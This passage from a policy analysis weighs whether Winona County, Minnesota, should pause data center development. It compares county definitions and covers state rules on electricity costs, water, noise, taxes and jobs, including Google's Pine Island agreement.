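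A county also has to decide whether to restrict additions to existing facilities. The Journal's *Incoming public hearing on data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the draft Brown County, Minnesota, took to its November hearing covered "permitting, expanding, or establishing" data centers. A ban on expansion prevents a company from opening a small site before the pause and enlarging it later. With a definition as broad as Oneida County's, the ban could also stop an existing business from adding a server room.

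Winona County could start with Oneida County's purpose test and exclude computer rooms that support another main use on the same site. That would leave out a clinic's or factory's computer room but include a campus that a technology company built for itself. The wording would not have to be permanent. In the resolution that created its pause, Woodbury County (2026) ordered a review to propose updated definitions and standards for data centers. A broad definition does less harm in an ordinance that can last at most two years than in permanent zoning, as long as the county has some way to deal with a facility it never meant to stop.

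### Proposals during the study

Winona County's draft would let data center proposals come before the county board during the study. By contrast, Oneida County may not accept, process or approve applications for new data centers during its pause, and Dane County may not receive applications for hyperscale data centers during its pause.

The Wisconsin approach may be partly a response to a state law that prohibits development moratoriums. Dane County's attorneys reexamined the law after seeing Manitowoc County's pause and found that the pause's wording avoided the prohibition, Pittman reported in the Madison newspaper Isthmus. Dane County then moved to adopt a similar measure. Winona County does not face that prohibition, because Minnesota law expressly authorizes interim ordinances.

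Refusing to accept applications could also backfire in Minnesota. Even if a county employee mailed an application back unopened, the company could argue that the period set by the sixty-day law had started, then claim automatic approval once it ended. Accepting the application and denying it would be safer for the county.

The draft's provision is riskier if it lets the board approve projects during the study. The board would have to judge a data center under the same zoning ordinance it had just called inadequate, and the sixty-day law could force a decision before the study was finished. The first company to apply might shape the county's permanent rules, since officials would be reluctant to adopt standards that a project they had approved failed to meet. Approving one data center would also make it harder to refuse the next, because Minnesota courts require that a pause not discriminate,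 and a second developer would ask why the first had received an exception.

But a pause with no exceptions can also cause problems. A broad definition will eventually cover a small facility that nobody objects to. A landowner who has already spent heavily on a project may have a claim for an exemption or damages, and considering that claim at a public meeting is cheaper for a county than doing so in court. Inver Grove Heights exempted a data center from its pause only after the developer had sued. The provision could also give elected officials more control than they have now. If a data center is already a permitted use in New Hartford Township's industrial zone, county staff might otherwise approve it without a vote by the county board.

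The board could get most of these benefits by limiting what it may approve. It could hear any company's plan but grant exemptions only after a public hearing and only on grounds written into the ordinance, such as small size or serious financial hardship. Without such limits, the ordinance would in effect require every data center to get the board's permission, which might be sensible but would be weaker than a pause.

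### Five test cases

The table applies the three Minnesota and Wisconsin definitions to projects that might appear in Winona County. The answers for the two computer campuses on township land assume that the county's pause applies there.

| Project | Who controls zoning | Le Sueur County's definition | Dane County's definition | Oneida County's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW campus in New Hartford Township's industrial zone | County | Covered if it serves outside clients | Covered | Covered |
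| The same campus on land a city has annexed | City | Outside the pause | Outside the pause | Outside the pause |
| The same campus in a township with its own zoning | Township, subject to county minimums | Covered if it serves outside clients | Covered | Covered |
| A hospital's server room | Usually a city | Not covered | Not covered at ordinary size | Covered if new |
| Cryptocurrency containers on a farm | County, or a township with its own zoning | Covered if the operator serves outside clients | Covered only at large scale | Covered |

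The pause would matter most for a campus in New Hartford Township. Without it, the developer could say that the project was a permitted use and ask county staff to approve it. If the pause were in effect, the county could refuse, or the developer could take the proposal to the county board.

The industrial zone might not suit the project anyway. The Pine Island project would occupy 482 acres. If a campus in New Hartford Township needed more land than the industrial zone offered, the developer would have to ask the county board to rezone surrounding farmland. A two-story building with cooling equipment on the roof could also exceed the 35-foot height limit. The developer would then need the board of adjustment to grant a variance, which is an exception to the zoning standards.

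If a city annexed the land for the same campus, the county's definition would no longer matter. The developer would still have to persuade the city council if the city had its own pause or its zoning did not allow data centers. But if the council wanted the project, the county could not use its pause to prevent it.

The hardest case is the same campus proposed in a township that has its own zoning and wants to approve the project during the county's pause. A township that does not want a data center can keep one out under its own rules.

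The county could argue that an approval would make the township's zoning less restrictive than the county's, which section 394.33 forbids. State law defines official controls to include "policies" as well as standards, and a temporary halt to a land use is a policy that controls development. The township could answer that section 394.33 protects only "standards", and that a pause exists because the county has no standards for data centers yet. It could also point to Dunsmoor's account, in which self-zoned townships are outside the county's control.

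The county has the better reading, but it could lose that advantage through careless drafting. Its claim would be much stronger if the ordinance prohibited data centers on all land outside the cities than if it only stopped county employees from issuing permits, which would not bind townships. The county's existing rules may also help. If they allow data centers only in general industry districts, a township that allowed them on its farmland might already be less restrictive than the county, even without a pause.

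Winona County's ordinance expressly excludes areas with a local zoning ordinance from its rural heritage district, which covers older houses on rural land. Its general statement of the county's jurisdiction covers all land outside the cities, with no such exception. This suggests that when the county intends to exempt townships with their own zoning, it does so explicitly.

A server room at a hospital in the city of Winona would be outside the county's pause under any definition, but one at a rural health facility could be inside it, depending on the definition. Oneida County's definition could cover a new server room because the room is a portion of a facility and its main purpose is to house computers. Winona County's current zoning would normally treat the same room as an accessory use, meaning one that serves the main use of the property. If the health facility put up a separate building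 and rented computer space to other clinics, the county would have more reason to call the building a data center.

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital money by running many computers, and some keep them in shipping containers that a truck could deliver to a farm. A farmer would have trouble justifying the containers as farm equipment, because the agricultural district allows incidental structures only if they are necessary to farming or another allowed use. The operator would probably have to apply for a conditional use permit and argue that the containers resemble something on the district's list.

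Le Sueur County's definition would probably exclude a miner who worked only for himself, since he would have no clients, but it could include a company that rented space to other miners. Dane County's definition would exclude some large operations. A 40-foot container has about 320 square feet of floor space, so 31 of them would fall just short of the 10,000-square-foot threshold. If each drew about one megawatt, the site would use roughly 31 megawatts without meeting the definition.

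Winona County could settle whether the pause covers cryptocurrency mining by naming it in its ordinance. *An Ordinance Amending the City Code to Establish Regulations Governing Data Center* (2026), a draft from the City of Harmony, a small city just south of Winona County, applies to both data centers and "cryptocurrency mining facilities." It would allow them only in a new industrial technology district.

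## The effects the county would study and who already regulates them

Once Winona County defines what counts as a data center, its study has to turn concerns about data centers into zoning standards. Dunsmoor named five subjects: electricity, water, land, noise and developers' investment in local infrastructure. Tax revenue and jobs also belong on that list, because they are usually why a local government wants a data center.

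State agencies already regulate several of these effects, but many of the state's special rules for data centers apply only at 100 megawatts and above. Its rules on who pays for the electricity also do not bind every utility in the county.

### Electricity and other customers' bills

A 100-megawatt data center running at 80% load draws 80 megawatts on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours.

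*Massive data centers lay roots in the Ninth District* (Chinander, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article, cites a newspaper's estimate that all Minnesota households together use about 2,300 megawatts. That is about one kilowatt for each of the state's roughly 2.3 million households. At that rate, Winona County's roughly 20,000 households would draw about 20 megawatts, and the data center would draw about four times as much.

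A customer as large as a data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility must collect $100 million a year to pay for its existing power plants and lines. If a data center pays $20 million of that and causes no new costs, everyone else pays $80 million. But if serving the data center costs the utility another $30 million a year, and the data center still pays only $20 million, everyone else pays $110 million.

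Data centers have both raised and lowered bills for Montana-Dakota Utilities customers in North Dakota. In Williston, a data center added more than 100 megawatts of demand in 2023 and strained the transmission lines. The utility said this led grid operators to charge it twice, and it passed the cost on to customers. In Ellendale, transmission revenue from a nearby data center let the utility cut bills by an average of nearly $6 a month, according to Chinander.

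Minnesota lawmakers addressed the problem in June 2025. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 12--H.F.No. 16* requires the state Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electric rates, only to "consider how best to achieve" a set of "required outcomes". These include assigning "all costs attributable to the utility's very large customers" to those customers. Agreements would also protect everyone else from stranded costs, meaning the cost of equipment that a utility built for a customer who then leaves. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Service to Very Large Customers* (2025) notes that a 2026 law amended this subdivision, so the county's study should use the amended text.

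The commission set the terms for Xcel Energy, the state's largest electric utility, in May 2026. According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026), they apply to new customers of 100 megawatts or more, and to customers of 20 to 100 megawatts if Xcel must make significant changes to its system to serve them. The main terms are:

- The standard contract lasts 15 years, and a customer must give 24 months' notice before leaving.
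- The minimum bill and the exit fee are based on 80% of the capacity the customer contracted for.
- The customer pays directly for the transmission and distribution upgrades it needs.
- Xcel must show that the customer's electricity will meet the state's renewable and carbon-free standards.

Under the second term, a data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 30 would still pay for 80. That protects other customers if demand for computing falls short of a company's forecast, but it protects them less from costs that continue after the contract ends.

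The commission also told Xcel to file, by 1 December 2026, a separate tariff that would let very large customers pay for new clean power, according to ELPC, an environmental law group. Regulators may still revise how they divide the costs. Joseph Sullivan, the commission's vice chair, is concerned that the methods for data centers are becoming too complex, according to *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases* (Howland, 2026).

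These protections leave a gap in Winona County because the 2025 act covers "public utilities", which in Minnesota generally means investor-owned companies. Minnesota Business First Stop's *Data Center Regulatory Coordination* (2026), a presentation by several state agencies, lists three proceedings to set these terms, one for each investor-owned electric utility. Xcel serves the city of Winona, but MiEnergy Cooperative serves much of the surrounding countryside, where the county controls zoning.

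A cooperative's customers own it and elect its board, so they can object to a bad contract, but they would also bear its cost. One model is a tariff proposed by Dakota Electric Association, a cooperative south of the Twin Cities whose rates the state does regulate. The cooperative has asked the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission to approve the tariff, which would require a reviewed agreement for any member using 50 megawatts or more, according to the commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process*.

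State law also lets a large customer outside a city ask the commission for permission to buy from a different utility. A developer in New Hartford Township might therefore still buy from Xcel, on Xcel's terms. The county has no power over electric rates in either case, but it could require an applicant to identify its utility and describe the agreement so that the county board would know which rules applied.

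### Google's agreement with Xcel Energy

The Pine Island data center, which Ryan Companies is developing as Project Skyway, is the first large test of these protections in southeast Minnesota. Google announced in February 2026 that it would use the data center. Xcel filed the electricity agreement with the commission on 14 April.

The agreement for Google's Pine Island data center is for 780 megawatts, according to UA.News' *Google offers deal for 780 MW data center in Minnesota*, which summarizes a report by the energy site OilPrice. FOX 9's *Pine Island Google data center construction halted by court* reports that the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which sued over the project, said the data center could eventually need up to 2,700 megawatts.

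Google has promised to pay all the costs of its electric service. Kobor (2026), in *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*, writes that the agreement would add 1,400 megawatts of wind power, 200 megawatts of solar power and 300 megawatts of battery storage to Xcel's system. Google would also put $50 million toward a network of smaller batteries.

The new wind and solar power might produce roughly as much electricity in a year as the data center used. At 80% load, the 780-megawatt data center would use about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year. The wind turbines and solar panels would produce about that much if the turbines averaged 42% of their capacity and the panels averaged 20%.

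However, they would not produce it during the same hours. The large battery could run for 100 hours, according to Xcel Energy, but its 300 megawatts would cover less than half of the data center's average demand. During a long windless stretch in January, other power plants would have to supply the rest. The commission has to decide, among other things, who pays for that backup capacity.

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison, whose office represents residential and small-business customers before the commission, objected to the agreement on 1 October. Xcel had not shown that Google would cover all its costs, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison’s office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* (2026). He was most concerned about what would happen after the 15-year contract ended, or if Google left early, according to MPR News' *Ellison* (2026).

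For example, if Xcel built a $1 billion power plant for Google and spread the cost evenly over 30 years, $500 million would remain when the contract ended. If Google didn't renew and no other customer needed the power, Xcel would try to recover that amount from its remaining customers.

The agreement does have protections. Google would make minimum payments on at least 75% of its contracted capacity and could owe eight years of those payments if it left early, UA.News reports. But the commission adopted an 80% minimum a month after Xcel filed the agreement, and it could insist on that higher figure.

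Xcel says the deal would save customers more than $1 billion, while Ellison's office calculates that it would cost them a net $1.1 billion, according to CBS News' *Minnesota AG warns of Xcel Energy rate hike*. Xcel called the office's comments "inconsistent with the facts in the docket" and said Google would also pay a fair share of the existing system's costs. The two estimates are more than $2 billion apart, and outsiders cannot easily reconcile them because Xcel redacted almost all the dollar amounts.

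Ellison was running for reelection when he objected, so some caution about the timing is reasonable. But his opponent agreed that an attorney general should step in if an agreement illegally shifted costs onto households.

Xcel's customers in the city of Winona have a stake in this dispute even if nobody builds a data center in their county. A pause in Winona County would not protect them from a bad agreement in Pine Island or keep them from saving money under a good one.

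### Water and the limestone under the county

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and how much water it needs depends on how that heat leaves the building. In evaporative cooling, some of the water that absorbs the heat evaporates, so the operator must keep adding more. In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates between the computers and the cooling equipment. If fans and chillers pass the heat to the outside air, the data center uses little water but more electricity.

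The term "closed loop" can be misleading, because the loop that cools the computers may pass its heat to a second system that evaporates water. The county would need to ask about the whole cooling system.

Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt data center that relied entirely on evaporation for cooling would evaporate about 270 million gallons of water a year. Few in Minnesota would do so, because cold air can provide much of the cooling in winter.

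Actual water use nationwide is much lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data center energy estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about a tenth of a gallon per kilowatt-hour. The Pine Island project's first environmental review gave an even lower figure, 55.7 million gallons a year for the whole site, about half as much as the city already uses, according to UA.News. The table applies each rate to a 100-megawatt data center at 80% load.

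| Basis | Water per year |
|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | About 270 million gallons |
| US average for 2023 | About 70 million gallons |
| Pine Island's estimate, if it was for 780 megawatts | About 7 million gallons |

The Pine Island figure is the least reliable. The environmental review studied a "technology center" and "light industrial development", according to the lawsuit, and did not name Google, so the water estimate and the 780 megawatts may be for different designs. According to CBS News' *Watchdog secures settlement with Pine Island over Google data center concerns*, Kathryn Hoffman, who leads the group that sued, said in late October that nobody could yet say how much water the project would use.

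The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources regulates large water withdrawals. Anyone who takes more than 10,000 gallons a day or a million gallons a year generally needs a permit. The 2025 act added rules for data centers of at least 100 megawatts that would consume more than 100 million gallons a year. Before issuing a permit for such a center, the department must ensure that the project adequately protects public health and safety, that the applicant has reasonably considered water-saving technology, and that conflicts with other water users have been dealt with. The department must also require a test of the aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water, if it needs the results to protect the public.

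Miller writes in *Water Law Changes Affect Data Centers* that these rules also apply when a city supplies the water, and that the department may put the conditions in the city's permit. State law places data centers in the fifth of six priority groups for water use, so if supplies ran short, the state could restrict their use before that of households, farms or power plants.

The 100-million-gallon threshold leaves out many projects. In the table, only the fully evaporative design exceeds it, and Pine Island's estimate would also fall below it. Even above the threshold, a developer must consider a closed-loop system but does not have to install one. Bills in 2026 would have required hyperscale data centers to get their own water permits instead of relying on a city's, but lawmakers adjourned without passing any new restrictions, according to MPR News' *At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from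 unions, industry halted new regulations* (2026).

The 2025 act also lets the department review a site's water supply before a company applies for a permit, but it makes the information exchanged in that review nonpublic. Residents could attend a county hearing without knowing what the state had told the developer about their aquifer. Winona County could address this by requiring water estimates in its own zoning application. An estimate for the hottest day of the year might be the most useful, because an evaporative system uses the most water then and demand on wells is already high.

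Winona County's geology is another reason to study how data centers could affect groundwater. Much of southeast Minnesota is karst, a landscape in which water has dissolved channels and caves in limestone and similar rock. Rain and spilled liquids can drain through sinkholes and cracks in hours or days, with little soil to filter them, and reach wells or the springs that feed trout streams. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency pressed Minnesota to deal with nitrate, mostly from farming, in the drinking water of eight southeastern counties, including Winona.

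In karst, what a data center stores and discharges matters as much as the water it pumps. Diesel tanks can leak, and cooling water often contains treatment chemicals and concentrated minerals. An inch of rain on 100 acres of roofs and pavement produces about 2.7 million gallons of runoff, which a developer would normally direct into ponds. Sinkholes can open under those ponds, as they did under municipal wastewater ponds in Winona County at Altura in the 1970s and at Lewiston in 1991.

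The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency requires a stormwater permit for construction that disturbs an acre or more. The county can add its own protections by restricting where on a site a developer may put ponds and fuel tanks, and by requiring a geological survey first. It would have a weaker case for limiting pumping, since the state already does that by permit.

### Noise and backup generators

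Most data center noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from backup generators, which run during power failures and regular tests. The shift toward air cooling may save water but require more fans.

Minnesota's statewide noise limits allow sound near homes to exceed 60 decibels by day, or 50 at night, for no more than half of any hour. Equipment that runs around the clock must meet the stricter night limit. Over open ground, sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a bank of fans that produced 70 decibels at 100 feet would produce 50 at about 1,000 feet. Bluffs and valleys could raise or lower that level.

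State law bars local governments from setting stricter decibel limits than the state's, but Winona County can still control noise through distance, equipment placement, walls and enclosures. These measures may work better than a decibel limit because the state's measurements give less weight to low-pitched sound, such as the hum of large machinery. The county can also require a noise study before construction, when changing the design is cheap.

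A developer who wants more than 50 megawatts of backup generators at a data center must generally get a certificate of need and a site permit from the Public Utilities Commission, according to Minnesota Business First Stop. For the certificate, the developer has to compare alternatives and explore renewable power. The site permit requires an environmental review. Diesel generators totaling more than 80 megawatts require an environmental impact statement, the most detailed kind of review, while natural gas generators need only a shorter assessment.

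A 100-megawatt data center that backed up its entire load with diesel would need that full review. A 40-megawatt data center probably would need neither approval, but its generators might still require an air permit from the Pollution Control Agency, which aims to issue construction permits within 150 days.

A state site permit for a power plant normally overrides local zoning, so the county could have more control over the generators at a medium-sized data center than at a very large one. For the largest projects, the county's best chance to influence them would be to take part in the commission's review.

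### Farmland, roads and environmental review

Winona County has about 400,000 acres, so a hyperscale campus as large as Pine Island's 482 acres would take up about one acre in 830. But the loss would be large for a few farms and for neighbors who had expected to live beside fields.

A data center also needs land outside its own site. At seven acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, the 200 megawatts of solar power in Google's agreement would cover about 1,400 acres, nearly three times the area of the data center site. Pine Island also needs a new high-voltage line. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's newsletter *Updated DER and EV Data Resources Available* lists the line's route permit among the items for the commission's 6 August 2026 meeting. The state chooses the routes of large transmission lines and issues permits for large solar plants, so a county could host either one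 without having approved the data center that needs it.

Zoning gives Winona County its strongest powers over the data center site itself. The county can decide which districts allow data centers, how much of a lot they may cover, and what must separate them from homes and farms.

The potential benefit on Dunsmoor's list is that developers sometimes pay for roads, sewers and water systems that other people can use. This is a net benefit only if the developer pays for more than the damage and demand it creates. Construction traffic can wear out a rural road, and a sewer plant enlarged for one customer becomes a burden on the town if that customer leaves.

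The law limits what the county can charge a developer. In *Harstad v. City of Woodbury* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a city could not require a developer to pay for future road improvements as a condition of approving a subdivision, because no statute allowed it. That case concerned the law for cities, but Winona County would still be safer tying its conditions to needs the project creates and putting any larger contribution in a voluntary agreement.

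Environmental review is supposed to examine all these effects together. It does not approve or reject a project, but construction and government approvals have to wait until it is complete. State rules usually assign the review to the government most closely involved. On township land under county zoning, that would probably be Winona County, so the county might have to run the review as well as decide on the permit.

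For potential data centers, most local governments have used the Alternative Urban Areawide Review, which examines development scenarios for a whole area instead of one finished design. State officials counted 21 reviews for such projects since spring 2023, including updates, and all but one were of this type. A city can use it to study a site before a company has settled its plans, but the study can then miss how a data center differs from a warehouse.

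The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled in June 2026 that a proposed data center in Faribault needed more environmental study, MPR News reports. In May, a judge halted construction of a data center in Pine Island and found that an environmental group was likely to win on its claims. Ryan Companies estimated that delays could cost it about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

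The city settled the Pine Island lawsuit on 28 October 2026. Google and Ryan Companies must analyze the project's water and energy use, noise and light under the Pollution Control Agency's supervision, and construction cannot begin until both the agency and the city approve a plan to reduce these effects. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) reports that the city's earlier approvals remain in place.

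Hoffman said no state agency had previously conducted an environmental review of a data center in Minnesota. The results could be the most useful evidence Winona County gets, because they will concern a real project in a similar area. But this review came from a lawsuit, and nothing guarantees that the state will review the next data center. The county could require similar reviews in its zoning ordinance.

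### Tax revenue and jobs

A large data center can add a great deal to a small community's tax base. Pine Island's mayor, David Friese, said the first phase alone could double the city's commercial and industrial tax base, MPR News reported.

In Minnesota, a local government first decides how much property tax to raise and then divides that amount among property owners. Suppose a county raises $20 million from a tax base of $50 million, so its rate is 40%. A data center building worth $250 million would add about $5 million to the base, because the state counts about 2% of a large commercial property's value. If officials did not raise total spending, the rate would fall to about 36%. The data center would pay the county about $1.8 million a year, and a homeowner who had been paying the county $1,000 would pay about $910.

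The property tax benefit is smaller than a project's announced cost suggests, because Minnesota does not charge property tax on most business equipment. The computers, often the most expensive part of a data center, therefore add nothing to the tax base. A local government may also give up part of the revenue to attract the project. In Hermantown, near Duluth, officials considered giving a tax break to a Google data center that would bring tens of millions of dollars to the city and its schools.

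Winona County also collects property tax inside its cities, so it would normally receive revenue from a data center in the city of Winona or Lewiston. The county would not necessarily lose this revenue if a pause on township land led a developer to choose a city site.

The state also gives up sales tax. The 2025 act exempts a qualifying data center's computers, software, cooling systems and power equipment, including replacements, for 35 years from its first exempt purchase. At the state rate of 6.875%, a company that bought $1 billion of equipment would save about $69 million, and it might replace much of that equipment several times in 35 years. The act does not extend the separate electricity exemption to its new class of large data centers, and Chinander reports that Minnesota ended that exemption in 2025.

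In return, large data centers that qualify must pay construction workers the prevailing wage, earn an environmental certification within three years of opening, and pay an annual fee. The fee is $2 million for a data center of 100 to 250 megawatts and rises to $5 million at 750 megawatts. The money goes to energy programs for low-income households anywhere in the state, so Winona County could host a data center and receive little of the money.

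Jobs are the weaker part of the economic case. Building a data center employs many electricians, pipefitters and other workers for a few years, but running it takes far fewer people. Meta has projected about 1,000 workers at the peak of construction on its data center in Rosemount, south of Saint Paul, and about 100 permanent jobs. Some construction workers would probably commute to a Winona County site from Rochester or La Crosse, or move there only until the work ended, so the county would have to ask how many jobs would go to residents.

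The state does not require a minimum number of permanent jobs for the sales tax exemption. A large data center qualifies if it has at least 25,000 square feet and receives at least $250 million of investment within five years. In 2025, lawmakers deleted a sentence from the law that said the exemption's purpose was "to create jobs in the construction and data center industries". A county that wants permanent jobs should therefore ask for a company's staffing plan, though zoning gives the county no real power to enforce one.

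### The research that Lewiston joined

Winona County could build its study on existing work. Lewiston, a city in the county, joined Stewartville and Byron, two cities near Rochester, in a project to work out what local officials should ask about data centers. University of Minnesota Extension, the university's outreach service, gave the project a $200,000 grant, according to Ground News' *Minnesota cities are trying to decode data center impacts* (2026). Carrie Jennings, research and policy director at the water nonprofit Freshwater, led the researchers.

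The three cities were in much the same position as the county. Al Roder, Byron's city administrator, said the city had not seen a proposal and wanted to prepare. The researchers were studying the shift from water cooling to air cooling, which uses more electricity. They planned to release tools in August or September 2026 to help communities weigh tax benefits against other effects. The tools are meant for any large industrial user, so they could also help the county judge a food processing plant or a factory with similar demands.

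The project covers the hardest tradeoff the county would face, which is how data centers should be cooled. Requiring air cooling instead of evaporative cooling could protect groundwater by reducing demand on wells, but it could also increase noise and electricity use. General research can describe this tradeoff, but the county would still need information about its own aquifers, power lines and roads.

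Lewiston's city administrator, Ragini Varma, was also updating the city's comprehensive plan and reviewing its zoning. The county has a reason to work with the city on these changes, because a developer who found the county's new standards too strict might look next at Lewiston.

### What zoning can and cannot control

The table covers land where Winona County controls zoning.

| Effect | What the county can control | What it cannot control |
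|---|---|---|
| Farmland and location | Districts, lot coverage, buffers and rezoning | Sites inside cities |
| Noise | Distance, layout, enclosures and noise studies | Decibel limits stricter than the state's |
| Water supply | Information required from applicants | Groundwater permits, which the state issues |
| Water pollution | Placement of ponds and fuel tanks | State stormwater and discharge permits |
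| Backup generators | Placement, when no state site permit applies | Large generating plants and air permits |
| Electric bills | Nothing directly | Rates and contracts, which utilities and state regulators set |
| Power lines | Smaller lines that need a county permit | Routes of large transmission lines |
| Roads and sewers | Conditions tied to a project's own needs | Charges that no statute allows |
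| Taxes | Whether a taxable building can go on a site | State exemptions and property tax rules |
| Jobs | Whether a project can go on a site | How many people a company employs, and whom |

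## Whether a pause is warranted when no data center has been proposed

Winona County needs standards before it can make full use of its zoning powers over data centers, and supporters of a pause want it to write them before a company applies. Their case rests on four premises:

- A proposal could arrive before the county has rules for data centers.
- The current zoning ordinance would handle that proposal badly.
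- A year of study would produce better rules.
- The pause would cost little.

A Winona County commissioner could have doubted any of these four points and still voted in September to order a study. Officials, union leaders and residents elsewhere in the Upper Midwest have argued over all of them.

### Whether a proposal could arrive before the rules

Oneida County, Wisconsin, had no known data center proposal when it adopted its pause in August 2026. Thoresen quotes the county board's chair, Scott Holewinski, as saying that without rules, "it's almost like open season for a data center." WXPR's *Oneida County data center moratorium advances to county board* (2026) reports that Karl Jennrich, the county's planning and zoning director, had said a month earlier that many counties were being "hit with data centers."

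Winona County has at least as much reason to expect a proposal. *Humphrey School and Law School Experts Help Cities Navigate Data Center Decisions* (Graves, 2026) describes southeast Minnesota as an area that attracts data center developers. A developer that one county turns away may also try another. *Minnesota’s long-predicted data center boom is on shaky ground* (Martucci, 2026) reports that after Nobles County refused to change its zoning in April, the developer, Geronimo Power, said it would consider other communities that had expressed interest.

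A company could also be looking for a site without having made a public proposal. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that eight Minnesota cities and two counties have signed nondisclosure agreements about data centers. When the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato to ask whether the city would sign one, the city said yes five minutes later. Its staff then could not name the technology company that might use the site. The Journal reports that at Brown County's November hearing, New Ulm resident Theresa Keaveny asked officials to avoid such agreements, and Commissioner Anton Berg said he had heard the same advice at workshops.

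Opponents can answer that a large campus would probably need the county board's approval anyway, because the county has only one general industry zone and a developer who needed more land than it offers would have to request a rezoning.

That is roughly what happened in Hancock County, Iowa, which had neither a pause nor special rules for data centers. A company called MCNI asked to rezone 724 acres of farmland for a possible data center. The county's planning and zoning commission unanimously refused in September 2026, after about three dozen people spoke at a meeting that lasted nearly three hours, according to KIOW's *Rezoning Change in Hancock County Denied* (2026). A county supervisor announced a month later that the request had been withdrawn, KIOW's *Data Center Rezoning Pulled in Hancock County* (2026) reports. Elk River, a city northwest of Minneapolis, also refused to change its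 rules for a data center, according to MPR News.

These refusals show that ordinary zoning can stop a project, but only one that needs a zoning change. If a company could fit its data center into Winona County's existing industrial zone, the board might have no rezoning to vote on. A close vote is also a weak safeguard. Nobles County's was 3-2, so one commissioner could have changed the result.

### Whether the current zoning would handle a data center badly

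Elko New Market, a small city south of Minneapolis, paused data center development in May for much the same reason that the Winona County planning commission gave. Its zoning did not list data centers as a use in any district, and the city had received no proposals, according to The New Prague Times' *ENM Council moves forward with data center moratorium* (2026).

State Senator Jen McEwen of Duluth sponsored a bill to freeze data center permits statewide for about two years. She told Martucci that the largest data centers affect a community about as much as heavy industry does, but that the state doesn't put them through anything like the series of checks it applies to a new mine.

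Casey Jones, a county board member in Green County, Wisconsin, cast the only vote against a 12-month data center pause that 30 colleagues supported. Jones argued that zoning law does not allow a blanket ban on just one kind of business, and that "every business has its flaws," according to The Monroe Times' *County approves data center pause*.

Zoning often singles out kinds of business. Winona County's ordinance has separate standards for feedlots, wind turbines and outdoor wood-fired burners. But Jones has a point that a standard differs from a refusal. A feedlot operator who meets the county's standards can build, while a data center developer could only wait or ask for an exception during a pause.

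A county could avoid that problem by changing its permanent zoning immediately. Gary Rayhons, a supervisor in Hancock County, argued for this after another supervisor, Florence "Sis" Greiman, proposed a six-month pause that could end early or be extended, depending on when the county finished its research. Rayhons thought a pause would impede progress. He wanted the county to act aggressively on an ordinance with safeguards for residents, and he asked for a "roadmap" of the research needed, according to KIOW's *Hancock County Board Discusses a Moratorium on Data Centers*.

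KIOW's *Winnebago County Board Tackles Creation of a Data Center Ordinance* (2026) reports that the pause failed twice. Rayhons then proposed making data centers a conditional use instead of a permitted one while the county rewrote its zoning. Greiman agreed that the outline was a good place to start, and the supervisors sent it on for development, according to KIOW's *Hancock County Board Begins Ordinance Process on Data Centers* (2026).

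Winona County could do the same with a short amendment to its general industry district. The amendment would need public hearings, but the pause probably would too. Once the amendment passed, no data center could go ahead without a county board vote. Unlike the pause, the amendment would not expire after a year or require the county to turn every applicant away.

A conditional use amendment would give the board a vote but few standards to apply. Minnesota courts generally expect a county to grant a conditional use permit to an applicant who meets the ordinance's requirements. If those requirements do not mention cooling systems or distance from homes, the board would have to work out its position on both under the sixty-day law's deadline. The amendment is therefore a good safeguard, but it doesn't replace the study.

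### Whether a year of study would produce better rules

Supporters say local officials need time because few of them have dealt with a data center before. Caledonia, in neighboring Houston County, approved a 12-month pause. Jake Dickson, the city clerk and administrator, expects the city's planning commission to need all 12 months to study data centers and propose a zoning code, according to Selbee (2026), in *Caledonia City Council Approves 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. George Bureau, a supervisor in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, thinks his county's pause may lead to better data centers later, WHBY reports.

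Waiting could also give a county better information. Dave Sadenwasser, the zoning administrator of Vilas County, Wisconsin, expects more guidance from his state within 12 to 24 months, according to WXPR's *Zoning committee approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). Winona County could expect something similar, since Minnesota's legislature will meet again in 2027 and the new environmental review in Pine Island should produce detailed figures on water, energy and noise. The university project that Lewiston joined is also preparing a guide to choosing sites and advice on getting information from utilities, Graves writes.

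Officials might need time to check what they read about data centers. Wright County, Iowa, has published a series about them to accompany its draft rules. The series includes a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of 4,947 construction jobs for a typical 50-megawatt data center, according to Clarion News Online's *Wright County draft data center ordinance*. Geronimo estimated more than 1,000 construction jobs for its 400-megawatt project in Nobles County. If it meant a number close to 1,000, the Chamber's figure is about 40 times as high per megawatt. The two estimates probably count different things, such as jobs at suppliers or jobs on site, but a county that used either one without checking what it counted could badly misjudge a project's worth.

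Other officials doubt that a pause leads to better rules. Houston County, which borders Winona County to the south, declined to adopt one in July 2026, and Commissioner Kurt Zehnder called a pause a "timestamp". A pause sets an end date but contains no standard for noise, water or distance from homes. If the county has written nothing by that date, a developer can apply under the same zoning as before. A county that can write good rules could also start writing them without a pause.

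Wayne Kenniker cast the only vote against a yearlong pause in Dubuque County, Iowa. He said a "simple moratorium" was "not proper protection" for residents or the county, according to the radio station KHAK.

Oneida County once took a similar step while it studied an ordinance on large livestock operations, but never adopted the ordinance. Eric Rempala of Oneida County Clean Waters Action, a local environmental group, pointed this out at a July hearing. He supported the data center pause but said a repeat was "exactly what should not happen", WXPR reports.

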